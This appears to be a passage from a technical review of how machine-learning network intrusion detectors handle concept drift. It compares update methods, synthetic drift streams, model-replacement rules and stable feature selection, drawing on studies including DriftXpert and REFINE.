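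DriftXpert updates its model using only new flows, because storing old traffic may be impractical or raise privacy problems. It limits forgetting by keeping the first layer of the network fixed, averaging the old and new weights, and penalising representations that move away from those of the old model.

Zha and colleagues tested it on several months of traffic from a large company's external network in early 2026. The company's existing security system labelled the flows, and experts checked the labels. The table is calculated from the reported recall for each class.

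| Model | Old traffic, % detected | Old traffic, false-positive rate, % | New traffic, % detected | New traffic, false-positive rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on old traffic, no update | 95.0 | 3.3 | 89.1 | 1.6 |
| Trained on new traffic only | 83.9 | 29.1 | 96.4 | 0.8 |
| DriftXpert | 96.1 | 19.9 | 98.1 | 0.8 |

The update raised DriftXpert's F1 for attacks in new traffic from 90.5% to 97.1%. Zha and colleagues emphasise that it still detected 96% of the old attacks, but its false-positive rate on old traffic rose sixfold. An operator would notice the extra false alarms if an old pattern of benign traffic, such as a seasonal workload, returned.

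They propose labelling only the flows that the monitor flags as drifted. In the second month, the monitor flagged 1,357 of 42,875 sampled flows, which would take about 17 days to label at 80 a day.

### Streams with drift built in

Real traffic recordings are rarely labelled with the time drift began. *A Concept Drift Stream Generator for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Costa, De Paola and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by rearranging CIC-IDS2017 so that drift begins at a chosen point. The program groups similar benign flows and similar attack flows into clusters, then assigns some clusters to a main set and others to a drift set. It builds a stream from the main set and switches to the drift set at the chosen point. It uses each flow at most once and adds no synthetic flows.

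A random forest trained on the first 10,000 flows of such a stream kept its F1 above 0.9 until the drift began at flow 100,000, when F1 fell to slightly above 0.5. In a stream with stronger, temporary drift, F1 fell to about 0.4 and recovered when the main traffic returned.

REFINE, from the same group, also controls the ratio of benign to malicious flows and adds a test-then-train procedure. The next table shows F1 in percent on a stream made from CIC-IDS2017. Of the two updated forests, one replaces individual trees when it detects drift, and the other retrains after every window of 20,000 flows.

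| Model | Before drift | During drift | After old traffic returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, never updated | 100 | 39.9 | 100 |
| Forest updated on drift | 100 | 98.6 | 99.2 |
| Forest retrained every window | 100 | 96.2 | 92.4 |

Both forms of updating helped greatly during the drift, but the regularly retrained forest had lost some of its ability to classify the old traffic by the time that traffic returned. A test stream that drifted only once could not have shown this loss.

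The score of 98.6 also suggests that the labelling was generous. It is an average over the ten windows of drift, so the first window must have scored at least 86 even if the other nine were perfect, whereas the static forest averaged 40. The updated forest was therefore probably learning from correct labels within the first window.

Controlling the timing lets a researcher measure how long a monitor takes to detect drift, count the alarms it raises before the drift begins, and change one property of the drift at a time. But Costa and colleagues acknowledge that their source datasets contain no real drift. The program rearranges traffic from a single short recording, and in the REFINE experiments it made the drift as strong as the data allowed. Flows from one attack session can also end up far apart in the stream, which may help explain the perfect scores before and after the drift. These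 streams can reveal faults in an updating method, but they can't show how often real traffic changes or how much an update would help on a real network.

### Whether the new model should replace the old one

A drift alarm shows that traffic has changed, but a newly trained model may not do better. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues studied whether to switch to a new model after an alarm, using streams made from CIC-IDS2017, UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of benign flows left unflagged.

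A comparison between the current model and a candidate replacement can put the candidate at a disadvantage. In one study's early experiments, candidates had to use scaling and feature compression fitted to the current model's training data. On drifting ToN-IoT traffic, replacing the model after every alarm then gave a balanced accuracy 4.95 points lower than never updating. When each candidate used preprocessing fitted to its own data, the same policy gave a balanced accuracy 1.03 points higher than never updating.

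Candidate models also trained on fewer flows per class than the current model (512 versus 2,000). To isolate the effect of this difference, Fernández-Barrios and colleagues proposed updates at random times on traffic that did not drift.

| Change in balanced accuracy from updating without drift, points | 512 flows per class | 2,000 flows per class |
|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | −1.70 | +0.19 |
| UNSW-NB15 | −0.65 | −0.02 |
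| ToN-IoT | −0.24 | −0.01 |

On drifting traffic, the larger training sets improved the updated detectors by 0.53, 1.67 and 0.38 points on the three datasets, mainly by reducing false alarms. These figures come from a repeat of the experiment in which no identical flows appeared in both the training and test sets.

An operator can also test the candidate before using it. One rule in the study replaced the current model only if the candidate did better on 32 labelled flows, half of them attacks. On CIC-IDS2017 without drift, this rule reduced the loss from the smaller candidates from 1.70 points to 0.03. With 2,000 flows per class, it had no benefit on average. Testing the rule only with poorly trained candidates would therefore overestimate its value. The rule would also be hard to use where attacks are rare, because the operator would first have to find 16 attack flows.

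The evidence that updating can do harm comes only from the constructed streams. In 13 replays of traffic in its original order, replacing the model after every alarm never did worse than keeping the old one. Gains in the seven replays of the final set ranged from 0.9 to 36.1 points, with the largest when a new type of attack appeared in CIC-IDS2017. These replays use short, staged datasets, so they are weak evidence about the effects of years of routine updates.

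### How updates fail

Harmless changes can trigger drift alarms and use up labels. Across 250 alarms, Fernández-Barrios and colleagues found no consistent correlation between the drift score and how much the update helped (r between −0.01 and 0.05). The current model's recent accuracy was a much better predictor (r between −0.67 and −0.70). Updates helped most when that accuracy was low, but measuring it requires labels.

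DriftXpert's monitor also raised many false alarms about individual flows in a test where only a small fraction had drifted. Its accuracy of 81% and macro-precision of 50% imply that it flagged about a fifth of the unchanged flows and that almost none of the flagged flows had drifted. Researchers can check for this fault by running the system on one stream without drift and another with only harmless changes, counting the alarms and labels, and comparing the updated detector with a frozen copy.

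A detector that is updated after deployment can learn to treat a slow attack as normal. Suppose a data-theft tool increases its uploads by 5% a week, and a monitor raises an alarm only when uploads change by more than 10% from the previous week. After a year, the uploads are nearly 13 times their original size, and the monitor has not raised an alarm. If the detector retrains on this traffic as benign, it learns to classify the theft as benign. A monitor that compared each week with the original week would raise an alarm after two weeks.

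There is little direct evidence on this failure. Zha and colleagues include attacks that imitate benign drift in their list of threats, but they exclude drift that an attacker causes deliberately. The appropriate test is to add a slowly growing attack to the stream, let the detector update several times, and then measure how well it detects the attack at full strength. Comparing the result with that of a frozen copy of the detector shows how much of any loss comes from the updates.

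Forgetting is much better documented. Zha and colleagues split CIC-IDS2017 into old traffic and new attacks, and measured detection of both after an update.

| Method | Old attacks, % detected | New attacks, % detected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary further training on new flows | 10.4 | 98.3 |
| DriftXpert | 75.4 | 98.8 |
| SSF | 99.0 | 57.0 |

Testing only on new traffic would have made ordinary further training look almost as good as DriftXpert. To detect the loss of performance on old traffic, researchers can retest the detector after every update on a fixed set of old attacks and old benign flows, or use a stream in which old traffic returns.

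A detector can also train on its own mistakes. If it recognises 60% of a new variant's flows and uses its predictions as labels (pseudo-labels), the remaining 40% enter the next training set as benign. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues cite a malware detector that got worse in this way. Researchers can test for this by running the same updates over several rounds, once with pseudo-labels and once with correct labels, and reporting the share of attack flows that received the wrong pseudo-label. The August 2025 system adapted only once in each experiment, so its good results don't show whether such errors accumulate.

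### Updating the model or choosing stable features

Michel and colleagues argue in their September 2026 study that an updated detector always lags behind the traffic, because it can respond only after the traffic has changed. They instead select features that change little over time, before training any model. Their stability score for each feature combines the change from one period to the next with the total change since the start. A feature that drifts slowly in one direction therefore can't be rated as stable, which addresses the weakness in the data-theft example.

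Many of the candidate features come from a graph in which machines are points and connections are lines. Some describe communities of machines that connect mostly to one another, and others summarise the structure of the whole graph. A scan has to contact many machines whatever tool the attacker uses, so its effect on the graph may stay the same for longer than its packet sizes or timing do.

They tested the approach on UGR16 using retained expectancy, their measure of lasting performance. In the last test period of one scenario, retained expectancy was 0.60 for the stable features, 0.52 for graph community features and 0.38 for ordinary NetFlow features. The difference between the first two suggests that choosing features for stability helped more than using a graph alone. This fits the earlier finding that a model with community features could do worse after five days of training than after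 two.

The method covers only attacks that create new connections, such as scans, floods and contact between machines that do not normally communicate. A hostile request sent over an ordinary web connection may leave the graph unchanged. Stable features also can't reveal a change in the labels alone, as with the approved scanner.

Stable features are a sensible starting point because they need no new labels after deployment, and they may let detectors be updated less often. Detectors still need updates, though, since retraining made them perform much better in the replays when new attacks appeared. A researcher could compare the two approaches fairly by running a frozen detector with stable features and an updated detector with ordinary features over the same months, and counting the labels each one uses.
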